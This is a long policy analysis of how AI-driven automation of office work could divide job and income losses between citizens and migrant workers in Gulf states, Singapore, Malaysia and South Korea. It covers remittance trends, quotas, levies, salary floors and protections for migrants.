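Nepal's migrants sent home a record 2.363 trillion rupees in the fiscal year that ended in mid-July 2026, up 37.1%, even though approvals for new Gulf-bound workers had fallen by more than half since February, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s remittance boom is hiding a hiring bust* (2026). Remittances in the first three months of the next fiscal year rose by 16.7% to $4.60 billion, according to Review Nepal's *Remittances Surge 27% to NPR 703.7 Billion in Q1, Lifting Forex Reserves* (2026).

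In Pakistan, departures and remittances also moved in different directions. Shah reports that 75,663 workers left the country in January 2026 but 50,506 in March, a fall of a third. Remittances from July to October were $14.8 billion, 14% higher than a year earlier, according to Ahmed's *Overseas Pakistanis send home $14.8bn in four months*. Remittances to the Philippines grew more slowly, by 2.6% in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *Philippines Reports September Remittances Up 2.6% as UAE Ranks Fourth* (2026).

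Remittances lag behind hiring because they come from everyone abroad, not just new arrivals. Suppose 100 migrants are abroad, and each year a fifth go home and 20 new workers arrive. If hiring halves to 10 a year, 90 are left after one year and 82 after two. Remittances per worker would have to rise by only 11% to offset the first year's loss. Nepal's figures fit this explanation. Total departures, which include workers renewing their permits, fell by only 4% between mid-July and mid-September, based on numbers in Xinhua's *Nepal records surge of remittance, forex* (2026).

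Some of the money also came from savings. Migrants rushed to move funds out of the Gulf when the war began. The head of the payments company Onafriq told Bloomberg that an estimated 40% of senders were drawing on emergency reserves. In Kenya, transfers from the Gulf rose in March, then fell 18% in April. Exchange rates and a shift to formal banking also inflated Nepal's rupee total, according to Nepali Times' *Remittance up*.

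If AI slowly reduces the hiring of clerks, remittance data might not show it for a year or more, so record remittances in 2026 are weak evidence that families are safe.

### What happened to families in Bangladesh and Nepal

Official data can also miss a sudden loss, as *Migration and Resilience during a Global Crisis* (Barker, Davis and colleagues, 2023) found during the pandemic. Part of the study uses a 2013 lottery in which nearly 1.5 million Bangladeshis applied for about 30,000 visas to work in Malaysia. Because chance decided who won, winners and losers were alike at the start, so later differences between them show the effect of winning.

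By 2018, families of visa lottery winners had higher incomes than families of losers. Where the visa holder was still abroad, remittances made up 63% of the family's income. Barker and colleagues phoned 3,233 winning and losing households in April and June 2020. The losers' income had fallen by 48%, and the winners' had fallen by a further $40 a month, which erased the advantage they had built up over seven years.

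The share of households short of food rose from 2% to 48% among both winners and losers. Years of higher pay had not given winners' families enough savings or local income to cope better than losers' families. But they were no worse off either, so migration had probably still been worthwhile overall.

Very few of the migrants had come home by June 2020, so most of the lost remittances would have come from people still abroad. Remittances to the surveyed families fell by 61%, while official figures for Bangladesh showed a 5% fall. This comparison is inexact because the survey measured the change since 2018 and the official figure covers one year. Remittances fell by 65% in a separate sample of poor rural households in Nepal, whose migrants mostly worked in India or elsewhere in Nepal, not the Gulf. The official figure for Nepal showed no change. Barker and colleagues attribute the gap between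 the survey and official figures largely to cash that migrants send informally or carry home.

The pandemic also destroyed jobs at home, which an AI shock to Gulf offices might not do. On the other hand, many of the jobs lost in the pandemic came back. The study found that in villages with many migrants, even families without a migrant had more trouble getting enough food, and the same may be true in an AI shock.

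### What migrant income does for a whole district

Over decades, a district can lose much more than the remittances themselves. Khanna, Murathanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Abundance from Abroad*, studied Philippine provinces after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 suddenly changed what foreign wages were worth in pesos. The Saudi riyal gained 52% against the peso and the Japanese yen 32%, while the Korean won lost 4%. Provinces had sent workers to different countries, so some gained much more than others:

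shock to a province = sum over countries of (migrant income per resident from that country × change in its exchange rate)

In 1995, for example, migrants from Bulacan province working in Japan earned 3,540 pesos for each resident of the province, while those from Leyte earned 332. The yen's rise was therefore worth about 1,130 pesos per resident in Bulacan and 106 in Leyte. Khanna and colleagues compared provinces that had similar total migrant income but whose migrants worked in different countries, and checked that trade did not explain the results.

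In provinces where the shock was one standard deviation larger, migrant income was 13.9% higher 12 to 18 years later, and income earned within the province was 6.5% higher. In pesos, local income accounted for three quarters of the combined gain. Families used the extra money to invest in education and businesses, and more graduates then took better-paid jobs abroad. Education explains about a fifth of the gain.

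The study measured gains, and losses may not have equal and opposite effects. A family that has already paid for a degree or opened a shop keeps it when remittances stop. But younger children may miss college, and local shops lose customers. AI could also weaken the reason to study. If it removes office jobs abroad, a degree in accounting is worth less to a family that hoped to send a graduate to Dubai.

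### Where displaced workers could go

Some workers may find jobs in other countries, but 93% of the Pakistani workers who left in 2025 went to the Gulf. The UK was Pakistan's fastest-growing major source of remittances between July and October 2026, when the amount sent rose 19.2%, or about $360 million, to $2.2 billion. That increase may have come from people who had lived in the UK for years rather than from new arrivals. Remittances from the Gulf were about $8.1 billion in the same months, so a 10% fall would be more than twice as large as the UK increase.

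Fewer migrants can replace the lost remittances if they work in a richer country. The Daily Star reports that Bangladesh receives more remittances from the United States than from Saudi Arabia, where far more Bangladeshis work. But the people who lost jobs in Riyadh may not be the ones who qualify for US visas. In Zawya's *Global money transfers*, the economist Dilip Ratha says Gulf governments are recruiting more workers from Africa and Central Asia. That would help families in those regions but leave fewer jobs for South Asians.

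Care work and skilled trades are harder to automate, and ageing populations should increase demand for carers. But a bookkeeper can't quickly become a nurse or an electrician, and less skilled care work often pays badly. A Filipina household worker in Dubai whose employers left during the war told Arab News that she usually ate one meal a day while living on part-time work. If many office workers turned to such jobs at once, pay could fall further.

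Remote work would suit a displaced bookkeeper better. In the earlier comparison, a remote clerk cost a Gulf employer 250 dinars a month, or about $800. If most of that went to the clerk as pay, the family could live on it more easily than on the $420 the returning cook earns. But AI can do much of the work that employers can send abroad.

This is a particular problem for the Philippines and India, which export office services as well as workers. A Filipino accounts clerk who loses a job in Doha to software might look for one in a Manila call centre or back office, just as those employers' foreign clients are buying similar software. The country could lose remittances and export income at the same time, while returning migrants compete with laid-off office staff for the remaining jobs.

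Families often protect themselves by having several earners. A Filipina who lost her hotel job in Doha during the war told Arab News that she worried less about going home because her siblings also worked abroad. Having several earners works well against a war in one region, but less well against a shock that affects all their jobs. Suppose a brother keeps accounts in Dubai, his sister answers customers' calls in Manila, and each has a 20% chance of losing the job within five years. The chance that both lose their jobs is 4% if the risks are independent, but 20% if the same advance in AI would eliminate both jobs.

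## How Singapore, Malaysia and other countries divide the burden

Migrants make up about four in ten workers in Singapore, yet AI threatens citizens there more directly than it threatens most Kuwaitis or Qataris. Singaporeans mostly work for private firms, often beside foreign professionals who earn as much as they do. In South Korea, where few migrants work in offices, young citizens may already be losing jobs to AI. The division of losses in the Gulf therefore seems to depend more on what migrants cost to employ and where citizens work than on how many migrants a country has.

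### Singapore's ceilings and levies

Singapore has three main kinds of work pass, as the government's *Overall Population* (2026) explains. Work permits are for builders, factory hands, cleaners and domestic workers, S Passes for technicians and associate professionals, and Employment Passes for professionals and managers. In June 2025 Singapore had about 1.18 million work permit holders, 178,000 S Pass holders and 201,000 Employment Pass holders, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Foreign workforce numbers*. Permanent residents count as local staff, and official statistics group them with citizens as "residents".

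Gulf quotas set a minimum share of citizens, while Singapore sets a maximum share of migrants. The two rules are equivalent, since a 35% ceiling on migrants requires 65% local staff. The number of work permit and S Pass holders a firm may employ follows from the formula in the Ministry of Manpower's *How to calculate your quota and levy bill* (2026):

migrants allowed = local staff × ceiling ÷ (1 − ceiling)

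A local worker counts fully only if paid at least 1,800 Singapore dollars (S$) a month, or roughly US$1,400. The last column divides that minimum by the number of migrants each local worker allows the firm to employ.

| Sector | Ceiling on migrants | Migrants allowed per local worker | Monthly levy per work permit holder | Minimum local pay per migrant post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services | 35% | 0.54 | S$300–800 | S$3,343 |
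| Manufacturing | 60% | 1.5 | S$250–650 | S$1,200 |
| Construction | 83.3% | 5 | S$250–900 | S$360 |

These ratios affect whose office job is worth automating. Suppose a building company has 20 local staff and 100 migrants, the most it may employ. If software replaces two local clerks, the limit falls to 90 and the company must give up ten migrants. It would probably rather keep paying the clerks S$3,600 a month, even if they had little work left. A services firm with 65 local staff and 35 migrants would have to give up only two migrants after the same cut. If it were below its ceiling, it might not have to give up any.

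The ceiling therefore gives local clerks strong protection in construction and weak protection in services, where AI can do more of the work.

Singapore's levies are higher for less skilled workers. In services and manufacturing, they also rise with the firm's reliance on migrants. A services firm near its ceiling on migrant staff saves S$800 a month in levy when it automates a basic-skilled worker's job, compared with S$450 if migrants are less than a tenth of its staff. From 2028 the government will merge the two lower levy tiers and charge more for basic-skilled workers in shipyards and process plants, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Foreign Workforce Policy Announcements at COS 2026* (2026).

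These charges give employers a much stronger reason to automate than a small flat levy would. Even so, Ng found that high costs and unproven technology were still limiting the use of construction robots in July 2026.

### Foreign professionals and the salary floor

Employment Pass holders do not count towards the ceiling, and their employers pay no levy for them. Singapore controls their numbers mainly through a salary floor, which the ministry bases on the pay of the top third of local professionals. The floor for new applicants will rise from S$5,600 to S$6,000 a month in January 2027. It increases with age, reaching S$11,500 for applicants in their mid-40s, and is higher in finance.

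The S Pass works similarly, but the ministry compares salary plus levy with the pay of the top third of local technicians and associate professionals. From 2027 an employer must pay a young S Pass holder at least S$3,600 and pay the government a levy of S$650.

The floor removes most of the pay gap between citizens and migrants that matters so much in Gulf offices. A Singaporean bank gains little by automating local analysts' jobs before foreign ones, because a foreign analyst usually costs at least as much as a local one. If the bank employs no work permit or S Pass holders, the ceiling doesn't affect its decision either.

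Singapore gives local professionals some protection through a points test called COMPASS. Since 2023, most Employment Pass applicants have needed 40 points to qualify. Points depend on the applicant's pay and qualifications, the mix of nationalities among the firm's professionals, and how many of those professionals are local. A bank that automates many local analysts' jobs could therefore find it harder to hire foreign analysts.

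AI could also raise the salary floor without raising anyone's pay. If it eliminated the lowest-paid professional jobs, pay in the top third of the remaining jobs would be higher. A floor based on that pay would exclude more foreign applicants, including some whose jobs AI had not affected.

Residents hold most of Singapore's professional jobs. Over ten years, the number of residents in professional, managerial and technical jobs grew by 357,000, while the number of Employment Pass and S Pass holders grew by 24,000, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on EP Policies Supporting Local Employment Outcomes*. The increase in residents is nearly as large as the total number of foreigners on the two passes. If AI reduces demand for professionals across the board, most of those affected will be residents.

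### Who lost work in 2020

During the pandemic, migrants in Singapore absorbed the entire net fall in employment. They held 181,500 fewer jobs at the end of 2020 than a year earlier, while residents held 14,900 more, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Statement on Labour Market Developments in 2H 2020*. These figures leave out domestic workers.

Manual workers left in the largest numbers, but the number of foreign professionals also fell. Based on the ministry's workforce totals, employment fell by about 18% among holders of work permits and other passes, 13% among S Pass holders and 9% among Employment Pass holders.

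Formal layoffs account for little of the fall. Employers retrenched 15.7 of every 1,000 migrants and 11.1 of every 1,000 residents. Even if the migrant rate applied to everyone who held a pass at the start of the year, only about 18,000 migrants would have been laid off, or a tenth of the fall. The rest left in other ways, such as when a contract ended, and employers could not or did not replace them.

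Borders were closed, so it is hard to tell how many migrant jobs employers would have cut otherwise. The government also subsidised the hiring of local workers. Migrant employment reached its lowest point in December 2021, at 211,000 below its level before the pandemic, according to a ministry reply published in the Leader of the Opposition's *Employment passes issued to non residents who secured new jobs* (2023). It then rose by 167,000 in nine months, helped by the easing of border restrictions in April 2022. The pandemic shows that migrants can absorb a large temporary shock in a country where most citizens work for private firms, but not that they would absorb a permanent one in office work.

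### Jobs and layoffs since 2025

Migrant employment has since grown faster than resident employment. The 2025 figure comes from the Ministry of Manpower's *Labour Market Report 4Q 2025 Infographic*, the first-quarter figures from its *Labour Market Report 1Q 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from Xinhua's *Singapore labor market remains resilient in Q2, but conditions weaken* (2026).

| Change in employment | Residents | Migrants |
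| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | +11,600 | +43,900 |
| First quarter of 2026 | +5,400 | +4,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +2,200 | +9,200 |

Most new migrant jobs are in construction and manufacturing, so we can learn little about AI from the totals. The breakdown by pass is more useful. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of work permit holders rose by 10,900, while the numbers of S Pass and Employment Pass holders each fell by 900 (Tan, 2026, *Work permit holders increase by 10,900, but S Pass, EP holders decline*). The declines were concentrated in professional services, finance, and information and communications, where resident employment grew.

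They are also the three sectors where firms have adopted AI most widely, so AI may have begun to displace foreign professionals but not local ones. But 900 people are less than half a percent of Employment Pass holders, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend. Higher salary floors could have had the same effect. If AI were the main cause, demand for S Pass and Employment Pass holders should also have fallen in office administration and support, but their number rose there.

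Residents have also been laid off. Employers retrenched 4,800 workers in the third quarter of 2026, the most since late 2020, according to *Retrenchments in Singapore inch up in Q3 2026* (Lim, 2026). Layoffs remained high in information and communications, finance and manufacturing, and the main reason was business reorganisation. In the first quarter, professionals, managers and technicians had the highest retrenchment rate of any occupational group, at 2.6 per 1,000 (Malay Mail, 2026). A sector can lay off residents and still employ more of them overall when other firms in it are hiring.

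Retrenched residents are taking longer to find another job. The share back at work within six months fell from 60.7% in the first quarter to 54.9% in the second.

### What Singapore's AI survey found

Singapore has better official data on AI and jobs than any Gulf state examined here. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) reports a ministry survey of 2,560 private establishments, conducted between January and March 2026. The survey counted 28.5% as AI adopters, including the 7.4% that were still planning to use it. Only 3.8% had built AI into their core processes.

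Among firms that were using or testing AI, 6.2% had cut staff because of it, 8.5% had hired less and 18.9% had redesigned jobs. Since 21.1% of firms were using or testing AI, about 1.3% of all firms had cut staff because of it. If large firms were as likely to cut staff as small ones, this figure understates the share of workers affected, because 76.4% of firms with more than 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 23.9% of those with fewer than 25.

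The survey supports the idea that AI is reaching professionals first. Of the firms using or testing AI, 82.0% reported an effect on managers and professionals, 59.3% on clerical, sales and service workers, and 16.7% on manual workers. But an effect can mean only that people work faster, and most firms named higher productivity as the main result.

The survey doesn't separate residents from migrants, so a firm that let three Employment Passes expire would give the same answer as one that dismissed three Singaporeans. The survey also predates the more capable AI agents of late 2026.

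### Support for residents who lose work

Singaporeans who lose a private-sector job can't count on the state to employ them. The SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme pays eligible people up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Labour Market Advance Release 2Q 2026* (2026). The maximum averages S$1,000 a month, less than a fifth of the minimum salary for a foreign professional. When the scheme began in 2025, it excluded people who had earned more than S$5,000 a month, so many of the professionals most exposed to AI would not have qualified.

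Singapore's government relies more on retraining and finding people new jobs. It merged its skills and employment agencies in July 2026, according to Gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition*. It also subsidises career changes and offers traineeships to new graduates. These schemes suit workers who have lost their jobs but have skills that are useful elsewhere. They would help less if AI reduced hiring in several professions at once.

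### Malaysia's low levy

Malaysia relies less on migrants than Singapore does and charges employers much less to employ them. Documented migrants are about 15% of its workforce, and most do manual or service work. The government aims to reduce that share to 10% by 2030 under the Thirteenth Malaysia Plan.

Since 2016, employers in peninsular Malaysia have paid a yearly levy of 1,850 ringgit for each migrant worker in manufacturing, construction or services, and 640 ringgit for each one on farms and plantations. The higher rate works out to 154 ringgit (roughly S$50) a month, or about 9% of the 1,700-ringgit monthly minimum wage set in 2025. Singapore's lowest levy is S$200 a month. A charge as small as Malaysia's will rarely decide whether a factory buys a robot. The government has planned a levy that rises with a firm's reliance on migrants, but has postponed it several times.

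Malaysia has also changed who legally pays the levy. From 2013 to 2017, employers could deduct it from migrants' wages, but since 2018 they have had to pay it themselves. Employers might still try to recover the cost through lower pay, but they can't legally pay migrants, other than domestic workers, less than the minimum wage.

Economists disagree about what cheap migrant labour has done for Malaysians. Ang, Murugasu and Chai of Malaysia's central bank argued in *Low-Skilled Foreign Workers' Distortions to the Economy* (2018) that easy access to migrants keeps wages low and discourages firms from automating. Their argument fits the Danish evidence on refugees and robots, but their paper is a weaker test because it doesn't use a change in migration that was unrelated to employers' needs.

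Özden and Wagner, in *Immigrant versus Natives?* (2014), used labour force surveys from 1990 to 2010 to estimate how immigration affected Malaysians' employment. For every ten additional migrants in a local labour market, about four more Malaysians were employed. Migrants lowered production costs, and firms that expanded as a result needed more Malaysians too.

Whether these Malaysian jobs would survive automation depends on output. A furniture factory that replaces 50 migrants with machines and makes as much as before may still need its Malaysian supervisors and sales staff. If the government instead cut the number of migrants and the factory could not automate, it would make less furniture and might need fewer Malaysians.

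### South Korea, where migrants rarely work in offices

South Korea is a useful contrast because only about 4% of its workers, roughly a million people, are foreigners, and employers can't legally pay them less than citizens' minimum wage. The Employment Permit System, the main programme for manual migrant workers, sets a national quota each year and places most of these workers in small factories and on farms.

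Robots are easier to justify financially where migrants and citizens have the same minimum wage. In 2025 the Korean minimum was about 2.1 million won for a full month, or roughly 450 Kuwaiti dinars. With another 50 dinars for housing and fees, the robot in the earlier comparison would pay for itself by replacing 1.2 workers in Korea, compared with 3.1 labourers in Kuwait.

South Korea had 1,012 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, the most of any country, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Singapore came second with 770, even though migrants may make up as much as 60% of a factory's staff there. Electronics and car plants use robots heavily almost everywhere, so a country's mix of industries can affect its robot use more than migrants' wages do.

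The Bank of Korea has more relevant evidence on office work. It reported in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 had lost 211,000 jobs in three years, 208,000 of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, including 146,000 in highly exposed industries.

The pattern resembles the American evidence on beginners. A shrinking young population can't easily explain why nearly all the losses were in industries exposed to AI, though weak hiring in technology firms could explain part of the pattern. However much AI contributed, Korean employers could not have shifted many of these losses onto migrants, because few migrants held such jobs.

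### The countries compared

Singapore's migrant share comes from DollarsAndSense's *Understanding Singapore’s Foreign Workforce Numbers*. The Gulf's migrant share excludes the UAE, and the other Gulf entries describe common arrangements rather than rules that apply in all six states.

| | Gulf states | Singapore | Malaysia | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Migrants' share of workers | About 79% | Nearly 40% | About 15% | About 4% |
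| Main instrument | Minimum share of citizens | Ceilings and levies, with a salary floor for professionals | Levy and national cap | Yearly national quota |
| Where citizens work | Mostly government in Kuwait and Qatar, more often private firms in Saudi Arabia | Mostly private firms | Mostly private firms | Mostly private firms |
| What a dismissed migrant may do | Find a new employer, often within 60 days, or leave | Find a new employer, usually within about a month, or leave | Usually leave, because the permit is tied to the employer | Look for another job for up to three months, with limits on the number of moves |
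| Citizens' safety net | Public jobs and subsidies, with unemployment benefit in some states | Up to S$6,000 over six months, and retraining | Unemployment insurance for up to six months | Unemployment insurance for four to nine months |

### Which Gulf findings carry over

The finding that applies best to these countries is that migrants absorb temporary shocks. In 2020 Singapore's migrants lost far more work than its residents, even though its government employs only a small share of its citizens. All these countries tie a migrant's right to stay to a job, so a fall in migrant employment adds little to measured unemployment.

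Hiring rules also have similar effects wherever they apply. A Singaporean builder that has reached its ceiling on foreign workers has the same reason as a Saudi builder to automate migrants' jobs before citizens' jobs. But Singapore's ceiling does not cover foreign professionals, who do much of the work that AI now affects. The UAE's rule instead covers skilled jobs and few manual ones.

Singaporeans don't have the protection that a government salary gives Kuwaitis and Qataris. A Singaporean accountant whose firm needs fewer accountants can lose the job at once and then depends on savings, modest benefits and finding work elsewhere. Saudi Arabia is closer to Singapore in this respect because well over half of working Saudis now have private-sector jobs, although quotas still protect many of them.

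Migrants can absorb losses only in jobs they hold. In Qatar they hold roughly three quarters of the jobs most at risk from AI software, so even a large cut could fall mostly on them. In Singapore, Employment Pass holders had only 15.3% of senior management roles in multinational companies in 2025, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Breakdown of Senior Management Roles* (2026). If AI eliminated a quarter of those roles and companies dismissed every Employment Pass holder first, the remaining cuts, nearly a tenth of all such roles, would still fall on residents.

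## Policies that would change who bears the loss

When firms use AI to automate citizens' jobs, a hiring quota protects citizens better than a levy on migrants combined with a wage subsidy for citizens. When they automate migrants' jobs instead, the combination protects citizens better, but the state has to pay for it.

Many protections for migrants would cost Gulf governments little money, but they are politically difficult because the workers who would benefit have no say in the decision and may soon leave the country.

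### Four hiring rules in one firm

Suppose again that a firm employs 20 citizens at 6,000 riyals a month and 80 migrants at 2,000. AI could replace either 30 migrants or 10 citizens who work as clerks. The table assumes citizens and migrants can do each other's jobs. Savings are monthly and exclude the price of the software. The number of citizens is the number employed after the firm has adjusted its staff to comply with the rule.

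| Rule | Saving from automating 30 migrants' posts | Citizens left | Saving from automating 10 clerks' posts | Citizens left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headcount quota of 20% | 84,000 | 14 | 28,000 | 18 |
| Wage-bill quota of 43% | 84,000 | 14 | 28,000 | 18 |
| Levy of 800 riyals per migrant | 84,000 | 20 | 60,000 | 10 |
| The same levy, plus a subsidy of 3,200 per citizen | 84,000 | 20 | 28,000 | 10 |

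A wage-bill quota sets a minimum for citizens' share of total pay instead of their share of staff. The firm just meets a quota of 43%, because citizens earn 120,000 of the 280,000 riyals it pays each month. As long as all citizens earn the same wage and all migrants earn the same wage, the two quotas have identical effects.

The levy figures are too favourable to citizens. A levy of 800 riyals brings the cost of a migrant to 2,800 riyals, still less than half the cost of a citizen. The firm would therefore have reason to replace all 20 citizens with migrants before buying any software.

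### Basing the quota on pay or skilled posts

The two quotas differ once pay varies within each group. Suppose the 30 migrants whom AI can replace are office workers earning 3,000 riyals each and the other 50 are labourers earning 1,400. Total pay is the same as before. If the firm automates the office posts, a headcount quota still requires 13 citizens alongside the 50 labourers, but a wage-bill quota requires only nine. If robots replaced 30 labourers instead, the wage-bill quota would require 15 citizens and the headcount quota would require 13.

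A quota for office posts alone would weaken even faster. At 40%, the firm needs 20 citizens among its 50 office staff. Once it has automated the migrants' posts, only citizens remain in the office, and the firm could automate ten of their jobs without breaking the rule.

The case for wage-bill quotas is that they push firms to offer citizens better jobs, because a citizen who is paid 3,000 riyals to stay at home counts half as much as one who earns 6,000. But a firm could also comply by paying an owner's relative a very large salary, or by paying migrants less. If it cut every migrant's pay by 10%, it could employ two fewer citizens and still meet the quota.

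Saudi Arabia has tried versions of this idea but learned little from them. A 1969 law required Saudis to make up 75% of a firm's workforce and receive 51% of its wage bill, but Lopesciolo and colleagues report that the government enforced these targets weakly. In 2016 the government announced a score that would have rewarded firms for paying Saudis more, employing them in very well-paid posts and keeping them longer, as well as for hiring Saudis and Saudi women. It later dropped the plan and returned to a tighter headcount quota.

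Bahrain's parliament has backed higher migrant permit fees for firms where Bahrainis hold fewer than 70% of the jobs that citizens want. These firms would pay 20% more in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third, according to The Daily Tribune's *Boost for Bahrainisation as MPs approve expat worker permit fee hike*. If those jobs are mostly in offices, the plan would encourage firms to automate migrant office workers' jobs, and firms that did so would need fewer Bahrainis to reach 70%.

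A government that wanted to keep a quota could base the required number of citizens on the firm's staff before it automated, and fix that number for a few years. This would stop protection from shrinking, but it would also burden a firm that had cut staff because it lost customers.

### Replacing the quota with a levy and a wage subsidy

With a levy of 800 riyals and a subsidy of 3,200, citizens and migrants each cost the firm 2,800 riyals, as they do under the quota. The budget balances at first, because the levy on 80 migrants raises 64,000 riyals a month and the subsidy for 20 citizens costs the same amount.

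Automation upsets that balance. When the firm automates 30 migrants' posts, the state collects 24,000 riyals less each month but still pays the full subsidy. Under the quota, the firm would have saved the same 24,000 by replacing six citizens with migrants. The levy and subsidy therefore move this part of the loss from six citizens to the state. If the firm automates the ten clerks' posts instead, the state saves 32,000 riyals in subsidies, which it could use to support the clerks.

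Levies can raise a lot of money. The Saudi levy raised 56.4 billion riyals in 2019, about 1.8% of GDP, according to Lopesciolo and colleagues. The rate was still 600 riyals that year, whereas the example uses the standard rate from January 2020. A government that relied on this revenue to subsidise citizens' wages would lose some of it whenever firms automated migrants' work.

The best direct evidence on combining subsidies with quotas for employing citizens comes from a simulation of the Saudi labour market in *Nationalization of the private sector labor force, quotas, matching and public jobs* (Durand-Lasserve, 2022). Subsidies funded by levies or cuts in public jobs had only modest effects on employment and required a very large fiscal adjustment. They did less when quotas were binding, presumably because a subsidy for a citizen whom the firm must employ anyway mostly benefits the firm.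 Raising domestic energy prices and spending part of the proceeds on subsidies worked much better.

Subsidies have had mixed results. By 2014 Saudi Arabia was offering firms with the best quota records up to 4,000 riyals a month for four years for each new Saudi employee. Hertog (2014), in *Arab Gulf States*, found that many companies did not apply because they expected complicated paperwork. Older schemes usually ended within two years, after which employers often no longer considered Saudis worth their full cost. AI would make this problem worse if software became cheaper during those two years.

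A levy may also fall on migrants, since employers can recover some of it by paying them less. Hertog points out that nobody knows how much. One remedy is a modest minimum wage for foreigners, which Economy Middle East's *Can GCC redefine its social contracts for a sustainable future* lists among five proposed reforms. It would protect the lowest-paid migrants but not a bookkeeper who earns well above the minimum.

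Employers usually resist levies. Bahrain planned to charge them 75 dinars a month for each migrant, but settled on ten after businesses protested. The pay gap between citizens and migrants was 200 to 400 dinars at the time, so the levy hardly narrowed it. The government suspended the levy during the unrest of 2011 to support local businesses, and brought it back in 2013 with a lower rate for small firms.

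Bahrain is now trying a levy again. Permit and health-care fees for migrant workers rise each year until 2029, and employers also pay higher monthly charges, except for domestic workers (EY, 2026). *Labour Ministry confirms expatriate fee increases from 2026 in Bahrain* (Qayum and Maqbool, 2026) reports that the package includes wage support and training for Bahrainis. Neither this package nor Singapore's much higher levies test whether a levy could replace a quota, because Bahrain is keeping its quotas and Singapore also sets ceilings on migrants.

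### Letting firms trade quota credits

Under a credit system, a firm with more citizens than its quota requires could sell credits for the surplus to a firm that has too few. After automating 30 migrants' posts, the firm in the example has 70 workers and needs 14 citizens, so its 20 citizens give it six credits to sell. If credits sell for 4,000 riyals each, the firm earns as much from them as it would save by replacing the six surplus citizens with migrants, and therefore has no reason to replace them.

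The price of credits would hold only while other firms were short of citizens. If AI let thousands of firms cut migrant staff in the same year, they would all have credits to sell. If the price then fell to 1,000 riyals, the firm would earn 6,000 riyals by keeping the six citizens, but save 24,000 by replacing them. Credits can therefore protect citizens when a few firms automate, but not when most do.

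The consultancy Oliver Wyman proposes tradable permits to employ migrants. The government would set the total number of migrants, and permits would go to the firms where migrants add the most value. If AI reduced demand for migrants below that total, permits would become almost worthless, and the government would have to withdraw some to keep up the pressure on firms to hire citizens.

Both systems would reward fraud. A firm could add citizens to its payroll in name only and sell the resulting credits for cash. Gulf countries already have black markets in permits, and Hertog cites a report that 9,000 unemployed Bahrainis once made a living by registering fake companies to trade in migrant labour.

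Bahrain has used a simpler alternative since 2016. A firm that falls short of its quota can pay the labour market regulator, LMRA, for additional permits, according to LMRA's *What is the Parallel Bahranization System?* The extra charge is 500 dinars for two years, according to LMRA's *Is there a specific fee for the Parallel Bahrainization System?*, or about 21 dinars a month. In the first ten months of 2025, 2,200 companies obtained 37,976 permits this way and paid 7.88 million dinars, according to The Daily Tribune's *LMRA collects BD 7.88m from parallel Bahrainisation system in 2025*.

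At that price, the quota gives firms little extra reason to automate migrants' jobs and gives citizens little protection. The Daily Tribune's *MPs scrap BD500 Bahrainisation fee* reports that members of parliament nevertheless voted to scrap the fee, over objections from LMRA and the chamber of commerce. LMRA argued that firms would then rely more on foreigners. That is likely if the extra permits became free, but banning them would have the opposite effect.

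### Giving migrants more time and choice

Naufal recommends that Gulf governments provide unemployment benefits, retraining and other help to workers displaced by automation, both citizens and foreigners. Naufal also proposes online job matching, skills certificates that workers can take to another employer or country, and regular data on the jobs AI removes and creates, but does not say what these measures would cost or who should pay for them.

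A longer grace period is the cheapest protection. If a dismissed clerk has a 20% chance of finding an employer each month, extending the period from two months to six raises the chance of finding one in time from 36% to 74%. If AI reduces hiring so much that the monthly chance is only 5%, the same extension raises it from 10% to 26%. More time therefore helps less when jobs are disappearing, though it still gives a worker more power to refuse a pay cut.

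The main objection to giving migrants who lose their jobs extra months to look for work is that people with no income would stay, and some would work illegally. That is a real risk, but many already stay without permission when their time runs out. A government could require these workers to register with a job-matching service in return for the extra months, so it would at least know who was looking for work.

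Migrants who can change employers freely can look for another job before they lose the one they have. The UAE's 2011 reform raised pay by about 11% for migrants whose contracts had expired. Oman stopped requiring the old employer's permission in late 2006, and professionals' pay rose by 11% the following year. Hertog thinks Oman's change also helped citizens, because migrants who can leave are less attractive to employers. The number of Omanis in private jobs rose by 138% between 2003 and 2010, but Oman also taxed migrant labour to pay for training, so the rise can't all be attributed to the reform.

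Bahrain gave migrants the legal right to change employers without permission, but few used it. In the first quarter of 2011, nearly three years after the country dropped the permission rule, 4,271 of 453,661 migrants changed employers, and only 2% of those, or about 85 people, did so without their employer's consent. Hertog's interviews with employers suggest that most of these 85 were highly skilled. Other migrants lacked money, confidence or information about their rights, and employers could still have a worker expelled at short notice.

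Kalush and Saraswathi (2024) argue in *Reforms without Rights* that gaps in the law, weak enforcement and migrants' exclusion from other rights have limited sponsorship reforms across the Gulf. Hertog proposes adding job matching, legal information and support during unemployment, and stopping employers from threatening to report workers as runaways. These measures would make the right to change employers more useful, but they can't create vacancies.

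### Savings and insurance that migrants can take home

End-of-service pay is safer if employers put money into a fund each month than if they keep it until the worker leaves. Bahrain has made this change and Oman plans a similar one. In the UAE, workers earn 21 days' basic wage for each of the first five years, or about 6% of basic pay. Employers already owe this money to anyone who stays a year, so monthly payments mainly change the timing. If workers owned the contributions from the first day, a clerk with a basic wage of 3,000 dirhams a month would have about 1,050 dirhams after six months instead of nothing.

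Insurance concentrates help on workers who lose their jobs, whereas savings help everyone who leaves. A scheme that paid half a worker's salary for six months, even after the worker went home, would cost 1.25% of pay before administration if 5% of members claimed each year (0.05 × 6 × 0.5 ÷ 12). For a clerk who earns 4,500 dirhams a month, that is about 56 dirhams a month. If AI tripled the number of claims, the cost would rise to 3.75% of pay, or about 169 dirhams.

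These costs are affordable, but employers who pay the contributions may pass them on to workers by offering lower wages, as they might with a levy. The scheme could charge more to firms that dismiss more people, so that a company that replaces its clerks pays part of their compensation. Firms could avoid the higher charge by letting contracts expire, unless the scheme counted expired contracts as dismissals.

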